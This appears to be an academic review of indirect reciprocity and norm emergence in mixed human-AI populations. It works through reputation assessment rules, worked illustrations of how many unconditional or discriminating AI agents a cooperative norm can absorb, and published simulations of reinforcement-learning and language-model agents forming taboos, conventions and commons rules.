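Strangers who will never meet again need reputations to sustain cooperation. Suppose helping someone gives them b and takes c from the helper. Suppose also that people help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and that they know another person's reputation with probability q. Two of these conditional helpers each earn b − c from helping each other. A defector gets help only from people who don't know its reputation, so it earns b(1 − q). Conditional helping resists defectors if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. The reward for a good reputation comes later than the help that earns it, so Geng and colleagues multiply q by γ, the weight on the future, and the condition becomes γq > c/b.

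AI agents can affect both factors. Suppose γ and q are both 0.8. Their product is 0.64, well above the required one third. If half of the defectors whose records people would have known reappear under new names, q falls to 0.4 and the product falls to 0.32, so the norm fails even though nobody's tastes or payoffs have changed.

### Judging a refusal

The condition q > c/b takes it for granted that people who refuse to help a defector keep their own good name. Whether they do depends on the assessment rule, which turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. These are four of the rules that researchers study most:

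| Assessment rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Image scoring is the easiest norm to apply, because an observer only needs to see what somebody did. But under it, people who refuse to help a defector damage their own reputation. Stern judging avoids this by approving of such refusals and disapproving of help to people with bad reputations. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated selection at more than one level, similar in spirit to Hutchins's contest between moral codes, and stern judging won robustly. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, with unfailing punishment and prompt forgiveness.

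Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified. When everyone follows one of these rules and errors are rare, nearly everyone cooperates, and no rare rival strategy can spread. Under all eight, a good person who helps another good person stays good, and anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad person who helps a good one becomes good. The rules differ on how to judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps another bad person, and a bad person who refuses to help another bad person. Each of these three can be judged good or bad, which gives eight combinations.

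All of this concerns one donor and one recipient. In a common project, people decide whether to contribute to a group in which some members may have bad reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three-player public goods games in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* and found 128 assessment rules that sustained high cooperation even when cooperation was barely profitable. The rules share a principle that the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt": players contribute if both others have good reputations, but a player with a good reputation withholds if exactly one of the others has a bad one.

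If 20 per cent of a mixed population were AI agents with bad reputations and everyone else had a good one, a person would find exactly one such agent in 32 per cent of their three-player groups, and cooperation would stop in those groups. For 12 of the 128 rules, Wei and colleagues also found a tipping point. Once too few members have good reputations, almost everyone ends up with a bad one, and the population does not recover by itself. The pairwise models have no such tipping point, because under any given rule and strategy the share of good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts.

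### Errors and private opinions

People misjudge one another, and sometimes they intend to help but can't. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out how much of this error a norm can tolerate when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Helping has an immediate cost c, but it raises the helper's chance of a good reputation, which has some long-run value. For the norm to hold, the increase in that chance multiplied by the value of a good reputation must be greater than c wherever the norm prescribes help and less than c wherever it prescribes refusal.

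Under stern judging and simple standing, a good name is worth exactly b in the long run, which makes the condition easy to use. Let μ be the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, m the chance that somebody who means to help fails to, and ε the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. Either norm is stable if

b/c > 1/((1 − ε)(1 − m)(1 − 2μ)).

If all three errors occur 1 per cent of the time, the benefit needs to be only 1.04 times the cost. If all three occur 10 per cent of the time, it must be 1.54 times the cost, so a ratio of 3 is still well above the minimum. When all three errors are rare, the factor 1 − 2μ makes wrong assessments roughly twice as damaging as the other errors, because a wrong assessment can harm a helper as well as protect a defector.

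Under the exact conditions, the rule among the leading eight that tolerates the most errors is "staying", in which a bad person who meets another bad person remains bad whether they cooperate or defect. Stern judging and simple standing tolerate the same errors as each other, although simulations have often ranked stern judging first. Stern judging may do better than simple standing in simulations because those who deviate from it lose more, so selection removes them faster. Glynatsi and colleagues also confirm that universal defection is stable under every assessment rule, since a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

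These results assume that opinions are shared, and private opinions are far more damaging. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and refuses to help him. Ben thinks Carl is good, so under stern judging he decides that Ann is bad. Dora also thinks Carl is bad, so she decides that Ann is good. Ben and Dora now disagree about Ann as well as Carl, and they will disagree about the next person who chooses whether to help her.

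In a simplified model of how disagreement spreads, two observers see the same action and each independently misjudges it 1 per cent of the time. They will disagree about the donor about 2 per cent of the time if they agreed about the recipient, and about 98 per cent of the time if they did not. Starting from complete agreement, they disagree about 28 per cent of people once each person has acted 20 times. The figure climbs towards 50 per cent, where one person's opinion is no help in predicting another's. A lower error rate only delays this. Under image scoring, disagreement stays at about 2 per cent because observers ignore the recipient's reputation. The rules that best recognise a justified refusal can therefore be the most fragile when people do not share their opinions of others.

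*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) cites an evolutionary simulation in which none of the leading eight achieved cooperation with private opinions, and calls the general question one of the major open problems in the field. Some earlier models did produce cooperation, but they allowed strategies to change only in small steps, so free-riders could never invade a fully cooperative population directly. A follow-up, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), tested each rule against people who always help and people who always defect, and identified which features of the rules make cooperation high or stable. In a mixed population, the 2025 conditions apply only if members can see a common record, such as a public rating, rather than each having to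 form their own view.

### An illustration: how many AI agents can a norm absorb?

This example uses invented numbers. People and AI agents meet at random and play the donation game, in which helping has a cost of 1 to the helper and a benefit of 3 to the recipient. Each member knows another's reputation with probability 0.8 and treats anyone whose reputation is unknown as good. Justified refusals to help don't damage a member's reputation, everyone values later rounds as much as the current one, and there are no other errors. AI agents make up a share *a* of the population and never change their behaviour. The norm among humans is conditional helping, which means helping everyone except known defectors.

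Suppose first that the AI agents help everyone, including defectors. If all humans keep the norm, each earns 3 − 1 = 2 per encounter. A single human defector pays nothing, gets 3 from every AI agent, and gets 3 from the one human in five who doesn't know the defector's record. That comes to 3a + 0.6(1 − a). The norm resists the defector if

2 > 3a + 0.6(1 − a), or 0.8 × 3 × (1 − a) > 1.

This holds only while a is below about 58 per cent. Above that, fewer than about 42 per cent of the population will turn away a known defector, which is too few for a bad reputation to matter.

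If the AI agents refuse known defectors as the humans do, a defector earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 whatever the share of AI agents. This is less than 2, so the norm survives.

Discriminating AI agents can also help the norm get started. Suppose all humans defect except one conditional helper. The helper gains 2 from exchanging help with each AI agent and loses 1 on every fifth human defector, whom they fail to recognise. The helper's average payoff is 2a − 0.2(1 − a), and a defector's is 0.6a. The helper does better once a, the AI agents' share of the population, exceeds 12.5 per cent, and conditional helping can then spread even though it starts out rare. AI agents that help unconditionally cannot do this at any share of the population, because they give defectors as much as they give helpers.

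Between these extremes, the calculation shows how many humans must already follow the norm for it to gain ground when all the others defect:

| AI share of population | Humans who must keep the norm if AI agents help everyone | Humans who must keep the norm if AI agents refuse known defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% |
| 30% | 39% | None |
| 50% | 75% | None |
| 60% | Impossible | None |

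The middle column matters for recovery from shocks. When 50 per cent are unconditional helpers, the norm still resists a lone defector, but it collapses if slightly more than a quarter of the humans stop following it. An investigator who checked only the 58 per cent limit would miss this.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If members know reputations only half the time, the limit on unconditional AI helpers falls from 58 to 33 per cent, and discriminating agents must exceed 50 per cent before conditional helping can spread when it is rare. If later rewards count for 0.9 of present ones, the limit on unconditional helpers falls to 54 per cent. The example also assumes that people must help AI agents to keep a good reputation. If refusing an agent did no harm to a person's reputation, people would have no reason to help agents, whether or not they kept the norm. Conditional helping among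 humans would then survive any number of unconditional AI helpers, though the agents would get nothing back.

Like tit-for-tat, conditional helping cannot stop a population from drifting by chance towards unconditional help. If all the humans drifted that way, only the AI agents would still refuse to help defectors, and they would have to make up at least 42 per cent of the population to protect cooperation.

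### Generous or discriminating AI in published models

The illustration favours AI agents that discriminate, but some published models favour unconditional helpers, called Samaritans. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with 100 people and up to 100 AI agents. Its discriminating agents perfectly foresee what a person will do and cooperate only with cooperators. Samaritans produced more cooperation when β was 0.1, and discriminating agents produced more when it was 2.5.

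Their equation for a very large, well-mixed population explains the reversal. Discriminating agents give the benefit b only to cooperators, so cooperation pays once the agents' share exceeds c/b. Samaritans leave defectors ahead by c, but they also serve as role models who never change their ways. A person who copies a Samaritan becomes a cooperator, while no Samaritan ever becomes a defector. If people copy almost at random, this one-way traffic eventually converts everybody. For the donation game, the equation implies that all people end up cooperating if the Samaritan share exceeds 1 − e^(−βc). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the required shares are:

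| Intensity of selection (β) | Samaritan AI | Discriminating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

So Samaritans do better than discriminating agents where people pay little attention to payoffs, and worse where people quickly copy success. But the cooperation that Samaritans produce is not an equilibrium, since each person would still earn more by defecting, and it lasts only as long as people are slow to notice this.

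The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds that when people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation is higher if people disregard how well the AI agents are doing. This follows from the same mechanism. If people copy a Samaritan with probability one half, whatever it earns, the share needed at β = 1 falls from 63 to 48 per cent. Booker and colleagues found a similar pattern for Samaritans on a square grid and on a network with a few highly connected members. They placed the AI agents at random, so they did not test the effect of placing agents in the best-connected positions, which a popular chatbot might occupy.

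People in that model do not track reputations, so only the AI agents turn defectors away. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) lets people track them too. Its model has a population of 100, whose members can always help, always defect or help only those with good reputations, under each of the four assessment rules in the table above. When the benefit of help was twice its cost, cooperation failed without AI, but it became nearly universal under simple standing and stern judging when about 5 per cent of members were AI agents that helped only those with good reputations. When the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, about 15 per cent had to be AI agents of this kind. The formula behind the 12.5 per cent in the illustration, (1 − q)c/(q(b − c)), gives 1 and 10 per cent for these two cases if members know reputations 99 per cent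 of the time. These estimates are fairly close, which is encouraging for such a crude formula, since the paper's model also includes other kinds of error and random changes of strategy.

Unconditional AI helpers left human cooperation largely unchanged in this model, and a small share of AI agents that always defected destroyed it under every rule. Under shunning, discriminating agents raised cooperation sharply only if everyone regarded them as good whatever they did. If everyone regarded them as bad, a few agents still raised cooperation, but larger numbers reduced it, because the agents refused to help one another and people lost their good reputations by dealing with them. When Pires and Santos ran the model with people unable to copy AI agents, the effects were weaker but followed the same pattern, so discriminating agents work partly by changing which strategies benefit people most.

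### When the response depends on the individual

A public goods game makes it harder for an AI agent to discriminate, because everyone shares the pot. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, tried three policies in five-player groups, with 1,024 simulated people evolving over 10,000 generations. When AI agents always contributed, people were no more willing to contribute than before. A token's return to its giver is the multiplier r divided by five, whatever the others do, so r still had to reach 5. When people could program the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own tokens. (Michigan State University's *Study asks*, a news item about the work, describes this as making matters worse, but in the paper the threshold for people's own contributions did not move.)

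The third policy worked. Each agent copied the person whose turn it was to be scored, so a person who contributed brought in the agents' tokens as well. If a share ρ of the other four players are agents, each token contributed returns r(1 + 4ρ)/5, and contributing is worthwhile once the multiplier r reaches 5/(1 + 4ρ). If half of the other players are agents, a multiplier of 1.67 is enough. In the four-player game described at the start, where the multiplier is 1.5, agents would have to fill 56 per cent of the other places. The arithmetic is the same for an owner who runs several players at once, because one decision again determines several contributions.

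The model's assumptions favour this policy. Each game counts only one person's payoff, and all the agents in the group copy that person. In a real group of three people and two agents, the agents cannot copy everyone if the people act differently. If each agent copies one of the three at random, each person controls on average two thirds of one agent's contribution, and the multiplier must reach 3. The agents must also know in advance what people will do, and Hintze and Adami acknowledge that perfect mimicry is an idealisation. Repeated play would let agents copy what people did in the previous round, but then cooperation would again depend on how much people value future payoffs.

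Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fairness in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026). They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. Proposers could offer 50 or 10 per cent, and receivers could demand 50 or accept 10. There were 100 people in each role. Under the strongest selection tested, about 58 AI receivers that rejected low offers led people in both roles to behave fairly, but AI proposers that always offered half had no effect.

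A proposer who makes a low offer to a strict receiver loses the whole deal, which gives proposers a reason to offer more. A generous proposer pays strict and undemanding receivers the same, so receivers have no reason to hold out. An AI proposer that predicted what each receiver would accept, and offered half only to those who insisted on it, did better than either. Under weak selection, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make both groups of people fair. One agent seems unlikely to have this effect on 200 real people, and the result shows how strongly these models can depend on assuming that people copy each other almost at random and that machines never change their behavior.

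### What imitators and fixed agents leave out

Real people may not copy success in the way most of these models assume. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, review experiments in which people played with their neighbours on a network. Cooperation seemed to follow the rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, must exceed the number of neighbours. But people did not imitate neighbours who earned more, which is the behaviour the rule is derived from. A model can therefore predict the right outcome from a wrong assumption about how people behave, which leaves little reason to trust it once AI agents join the network.

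Conditions that do not depend on copying are safer to rely on. The threshold c/b holds for the learners studied by Geng and colleagues as well as for imitators, but the advantage of Samaritans under weak selection requires people to copy machines that receive lower payoffs than they do. An investigator can test whether a conclusion depends on copying AI agents by repeating the calculation with that copying switched off, as Pires and Santos did.

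The imitators in these models also lack the expectations that sustain a norm in Bicchieri's account. Their behavior changes only when one agent earns more than another. The models therefore represent a norm and a profitable habit the same way, and they leave out any effect that AI agents have merely by being present, such as making people doubt that the usual rules apply.

Treating AI agents' behaviour as fixed is reasonable for a simple program over a short period, but less so for agents that learn or whose operators respond to results. In the illustration, suppose unconditional AI helpers make up 60 per cent of the population and all the humans defect. Each agent earns 0.8 per encounter and each human earns 1.8. An operator who reprogrammed one agent to defect would gain 1.0 per encounter, because the remaining unconditional helpers would go on helping it. Operators have less reason to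 reprogram agents that refuse to help known defectors. Even if every human defects, such an agent earns more than a defector as long as agents of its kind exceed 12.5 per cent of the population. That is partly because an agent loses nothing by refusing to help in the donation game, whereas most sanctions reduce the payoff of whoever imposes them.

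## Letting norms arise among simulated agents

In the calculations so far, the modeller specifies a short list of strategies in advance. These calculations can show that a norm would hold once enough members followed it, but not whether agents would discover the norm or learn to enforce it. A simulation can test this. The investigator builds a small world in which agents can cooperate or obey a rule but do not have to, lets them act for a long time, and observes what they end up doing.

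Researchers simulate how norms arise using two kinds of agent. Reinforcement-learning agents start by acting at random, with no training on human writing, so their later behaviour results from the rewards in their world and from how the other agents behave. This makes them useful for testing whether a norm can arise from scratch. Language-model agents choose their actions using a large language model, which has already been trained on human writing, including a great deal about fairness and sharing. They are suited to studying what a population of real AI systems would do.

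### Learning by trial and error

The best-known experiment of the first kind dates from 2022. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which at a time shared a flat world of 33 by 12 squares. At every time step, the simulation went through the same loop:

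1. Each agent receives an image of the 15 by 15 squares around it.
2. The agent's neural network turns the image into an action, such as turning left or moving forward, and a prediction of how much reward is still to come.
3. The program carries out all eight actions, updates the world and gives each agent its reward.
4. A learning algorithm compares the prediction with what the agent received and adjusts the network slightly, so that actions that turned out better than predicted become more likely.

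Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the program draws another eight agents at random. A full run takes about a billion steps. Each agent has its own network and learns only from its own rewards.

In the previous section's models, defecting or refusing help is a single choice. In these simulations, an agent must learn to recognise an offender, walk up to it and aim before it can punish it. Köster and colleagues see this as an advantage over game theory, which requires the modeller to know in advance how everyone's choices combine into payoffs. They cite a simulation in which agents took turns cleaning a river, as human players did, although they could also have divided it into territories. However, the modeller must still decide what each event in the simulated world is worth, so the payoffs still depend on the modeller's value judgements.

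### A pointless taboo that helped

The world in the 2022 experiment has enough berries for everyone, in 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and an agent that eats it gets only 1 point from each berry starting 100 steps later. This delay makes the poison very hard to identify. The learning algorithm gives a reward 100 steps away only 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one (0.99^100), and by then the agent has eaten many other berries that could equally be the cause.

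Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which made the user lose 20 points and the target lose 35. Five populations had no taboos. In 15 others, the poisonous colour was taboo, which meant that an agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Whoever hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In a further 15 populations, a harmless colour was also taboo.

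Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned faster when a second, pointless taboo was added. In the middle of training, the groups with two taboos also earned more in total, even though they spent more on punishment. This advantage was clearest in the fourth and fifth tenths of the run and did not last to the end.

The order in which agents learned explains this. They first stopped hitting innocent agents, then became better at hitting offenders, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. A berry brings 4 points and being hit takes away 35, so an agent that ignores the poison has a reason to pass up a forbidden berry only if the chance of being hit for eating it is above about 11 per cent. Enforcement therefore has to become fairly reliable before agents have a reason to obey. A second taboo gives agents more offences to practise punishing, and this practice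 helps them enforce both taboos because chasing an offender is the same task whatever it ate. Agents still have to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately, yet late in training those with two forbidden colours ate fewer forbidden berries in total than those with one.

In Hadfield's theory, silly rules might instead help by showing members whether others are still willing to punish. Köster and colleagues' agents benefit from practice, so a silly rule could in principle help in both ways.

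Two features of the analysis are worth copying. The investigators counted each population as one observation, because agents that learn together are not independent. They also froze the agents' networks at different stages of training and tested each agent in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to fire at the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry, so the difference lay in what each agent had learned and not just in the agents around it. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79), but with two it was too weak to rule out chance (−0.39).

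An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison worked. The benefit of the pointless taboo tended to grow as each increased, but not steadily. Among groups of six to ten players, it peaked at eight, the size used in the main experiment, so the finding may depend a good deal on the setting.

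The experiment also leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult. The berries are plentiful and avoiding the poison benefits the agent that avoids it, so eating poses no social dilemma. Punishment normally does, because the punisher bears the burden while everybody benefits from the deterrent, but the experimenters removed this dilemma by giving punishers a net reward. They also supplied the taboos and the marking, as they acknowledge. The experiment therefore does not show a cooperative norm arising from nothing, but it is good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to operate a system of enforcement that rewards them, and that they have to learn this before they learn to obey.

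### A visible source of rules

In a 2024 experiment, *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues put a free-rider problem into a similar world. Their 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Planting brings no reward, so each agent does best by leaving it to the others. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. A ripe berry is worth 2 points to an agent that prefers its colour and 1 point to any other agent. Berries ripen at a speed proportional to the share of the most common colour, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. Even an agent that prefers green therefore does better in an entirely red field. If it eats whatever is ripe, it gets 1 point per berry in the red field, compared with an average of 1.33 in the mixture, but the red field gives it three times as many berries.

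The investigators compared three versions of this world. In the first, an agent that hit another lost nothing, and the target lost 10 points. The second had a hidden rule that everyone should plant red. An agent gained 10 points for hitting one that had planted another colour or stopped planting, and lost 10 for hitting a red planter. The third version kept these payoffs and added an "altar", a patch in the middle of the map that displayed the approved colour. An agent that stepped on it kept the image in memory. The altar is a simple classification institution of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe. The investigators identified it before the experiment began, which a fair test of that theory requires.

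Trivedi and colleagues found that agents with the altar collected the most reward and agents without any rule collected the least. Under both the hidden rule and the altar, more than 95 per cent of the field ended up one colour, but several agents under the hidden rule were still free-riding or planting other colours. Agents under the hidden rule had largely stopped punishing once the field was nearly uniform, whereas agents with the altar punished offenders more and more often. This difference in punishment is the more interesting result, since we would expect agents to learn faster when they can see the rule.

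The comparison of rewards counts berries and the losses of agents that were hit, but omits what agents gained or lost by hitting others. The experimenters again supplied both the rule and the reward for enforcing it, and the altar always showed red. So the experiment did not test whether agents would follow a new ruling, or whether two contradictory altars would weaken enforcement, as they should under Hadfield's theory.

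Later work has begun to fill these gaps. Trivedi and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Vinitsky and others in which agents have an incentive to imitate one another's punishments, so the experimenter has less need to dictate what is punishable. *Normative Modules* (2024) studied authority using language-model agents. The agents had to work out which institutions in an imaginary orchard the others treated as authoritative, and those with an extra component for this task did so faster.

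*NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in an established community on a grid. The newcomer has to infer the community's hidden norm from the residents' behaviour and from public sanctions while completing its own task. Of the 50 norms, 12 restrict where agents may go, 11 govern how or when they may act, 16 concern their behaviour towards others and 11 determine who gets a contested resource. As in Wynn and colleagues' debates, the norm exists before the newcomer arrives, so *NormGym* tests whether agents can recognise a norm rather than create one.

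*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. The altar resembles such a signal. But a signal alone cannot produce cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defecting has a higher payoff whatever the signal recommends. Repetition or sanctions must first change the payoffs, as the gain from punishing did in both of these experiments.

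### One encounter between language models

A language-model agent works quite differently. Its network stays the same throughout the simulation, and its behaviour changes only because the text it receives changes. The naming game shows this in its simplest form. Two agents each choose a name from the same list without communicating, and both score if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, ran the game with populations of 24 agents and the following loop:

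| Stage | What happens in each encounter |
|---|---|
| The agent sees | The rules, a list of names in random order, and its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points it won or lost |
| It chooses | One name, after an instruction to think step by step |
| It remembers | Whether the names matched (+100 points) or not (−50), while the oldest of the five encounters drops out of its memory |
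| It passes on | Only the name it chose, which enters its partner's memory |

The program then pairs two more agents at random. The instructions tell an agent to maximise its own points given what its partner does, but do not mention that it belongs to a population, so they do not direct agents to settle on a common name. Before the game, the investigators also questioned each model to check that it understood the rules.

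Every population settled on a single name. With ten names to choose from, three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters of the alphabet. Once everyone used the same name, they kept it unless the experimenters introduced agents committed to another one.

Some names were more likely than others to become the norm. When the letter A was available, populations always settled on it because each agent preferred it from the start. Without A, individual agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no detectable preference among the ten letters on their first move, but their populations still favoured some letters over others.

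Ashery and colleagues traced the origin of such a bias in a version with only two names, Q and M, using Llama 3.1. On its first move, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from even. On its second move, it nearly always repeated a name that had matched and switched from one that had not, so the overall share of M was 48.7 per cent. The bias appeared on the third move. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the names swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share of M rose to 56.3 per cent. More agents then met partners who said M, more of their matches were on M, and the population gradually converged on M.

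A developer who tested these agents one at a time, with empty memories, would have found nothing wrong. Developers should therefore also test agents in groups, or at least test single agents with many different histories in their prompts.

### From a shared name to a norm

A shared name is a convention in Lewis's sense, like driving on one side of the road, and nobody can free-ride on it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* therefore objects that the experiment cannot show where language models' norms come from, because researchers have known since the 1990s that rewarding agents for matching produces conventions. This objection limits what the result means for cooperation, but the collective bias would also matter in a cooperative setting if agents drifted towards a way of sharing that none of them had favoured alone.

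A follow-up by Flint and others (2026) gives further reason to doubt how arbitrary these conventions are. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports, the study used 11 pairs of competing words and found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Above a certain population size, every run with the same set-up ended on the same word. A large enough population of identical agents may therefore be able to reach only one convention, and an investigator who ran a single simulation would not discover this.

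To simulate populations of such sizes, Flint and colleagues measured once how likely each model was to choose each word after each possible history, then had simple programs choose with those probabilities instead of querying the model at every turn. This is practical with two words and a memory of five encounters, which allow at most 1,365 histories, but ten words would allow ten billion full memories. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reused the same probabilities to study agents on networks for up to 100,000 rounds, each with as many encounters as there are agents. With a live model, a population of 1,000 could need 200 million replies. The programs closely reproduce the models' behaviour in this game, but they cannot respond to anything outside the original measurements, such as an argument from another agent.

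Agreement is less certain when agents meet only their neighbours in a network. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, any agent could meet any other, whereas *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed 16 live agents on eight different networks in which each agent played with only three neighbours. The paper distinguishes populations that agree on one of ten names from those that fragment. Once all the members of a local group use the same name, they have no reason to change it, even if the group next to them uses a different one.

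### Helping strangers over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play the donor game, a social dilemma, over ten generations. Each agent starts a game with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor may give any amount of its resource, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round, with new partners.

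Before playing, each agent writes a strategy in words. When it is the donor, its prompt contains that strategy, the recipient's name and resources, and information about how the recipient has behaved towards others. At the end of the generation, the six agents with the most resources survive and six newcomers replace the rest. The newcomers write their own strategies after reading strategies from the generation before. Cooperation can therefore spread if generous but discriminating strategies keep the agents that wrote them among the top six.

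This design makes generosity riskier than the doubling suggests, because an agent survives by ranking above others and a donor that gives 1 unit loses 3 units relative to the recipient. Whoever receives in the final round never has to give afterwards. To keep this from distorting the scores, Vallinder and Hughes run the game twice in each generation, with the roles arranged so that every agent is a final recipient once, and use the average score.

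The results differed sharply between models. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative and ended with the most resources, Gemini 1.5 Flash came second, and GPT-4o populations cooperated least. Runs with the same model also diverged. That is plausible with so few agents, because an unusually generous or stingy first generation can determine which advice later generations inherit.

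Indirect reciprocity, in which third parties repay help to those with good reputations, could explain why some populations succeeded. Recipients gain twice what donors give up, so the formula in the previous section implies that donors would need to know a recipient's record more than half the time, and here the prompt supplies it. But cooperation might improve over ten generations without selection, because newcomers have more examples to read and so write better strategies. Repeating the runs with survivors drawn at random would test this. If cooperation rose just as much, selection would not be the cause.

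### A lake without stated payoffs

Agents in both games are told exactly what each choice earns, so a language model can more easily recognise a textbook problem and recall the answer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by not telling agents the payoffs. The agents fish in a shared lake and have to work out the effect of fishing from what happens to them and to others.

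An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the amount of fish in the lake. The fish then reproduce, fastest when the lake is half full. If a lake can hold 100 tonnes and 50 remain after fishing, 5 tonnes grow back in the poor environment and 15 in the rich one. If only 20 remain, 3.2 and 9.6 tonnes grow back. Each agent also eats a fixed amount per round, so an agent that catches too little starves. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone, when the first agent dies, or after 50 rounds.

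In each round, agents first decide how hard to fish and may then pay to punish another agent. Next, they see how a few others have fared. Finally, each proposes a rule for the community in its own words, all of them vote, and the program sends the winning rule to everyone for the next round. Agents judge for themselves whether somebody has broken the rule. They already have some norms at the start, because each receives an opening attitude such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

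Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested their simulated world with simple rule-following programs. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner, as experiments with people would suggest. They then ran seven language models ten times in each combination of environment and starting attitudes.

In the poor environment, populations of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models exhausted the lake early whatever their attitude. In the rich environment, the smaller models often did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught so little that one of them starved. DeepSeek-R1 populations often reached the 50-round limit in this environment, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o populations typically lasted about 30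 rounds. The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival in the rich environment, and starting attitudes for 2 per cent.

The proposed rules help explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1 agents quickly revised how much fishing their rule allowed and cautiously raised it after round 40, whereas GPT-4o agents barely changed theirs. Agents can discover that the lake would support slightly more fishing only by trying it.

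Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered. These are the average survival times:

| What agents could do | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from others' results nor vote on a rule | 16.2 |
| Learn from others' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a rule only | 27.1 |

The paper's average for comparison was 21.0 rounds. Populations without either process therefore collapsed soonest, but letting agents see how others had fared added little, perhaps because the agents that earn most in the short run are often those that overfish. Voting helped much more, especially in populations that started out selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. But it did not work for GPT-4o, whose populations lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models in this test.

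The agents in this simulation write their own rule, which neither reinforcement-learning experiment allowed. But the experimenters supplied the vote and the announcement of the winner, so every population had a working classification institution from the start. Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a population can fail when its members are greedy or when well-meaning members misjudge how fast fish reproduce. Giving a single agent its own lake would help to separate these causes. The agent would have no one to exploit, so if it ran out of fish, the cause would be poor judgement.

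### Choosing between the two kinds

| | Reinforcement-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random behaviour | Human text and the wording of the prompt |
| What changes during a run | The agent's network | The text the agent receives |
| Main cost | Very long training | A model's reply for every decision |
| Closest real counterpart | Programs that learn from rewards in a narrow task | Assistants and software agents that run on the same model |
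| What a positive result shows | These rewards, with whatever the experimenters supplied, are enough | This model settles on the norm with this prompt |

The agents in the taboo experiment needed a billion steps, but each step took little computation because their networks are tiny by current standards. The fishing simulation lasts only 50 rounds, but each of its ten agents makes four decisions per round, so one full run takes 2,000 replies from a large model. The main experiment had 420 runs. Gupta and colleagues chose voting over open discussion partly because every extra turn of conversation adds to the cost of a run.

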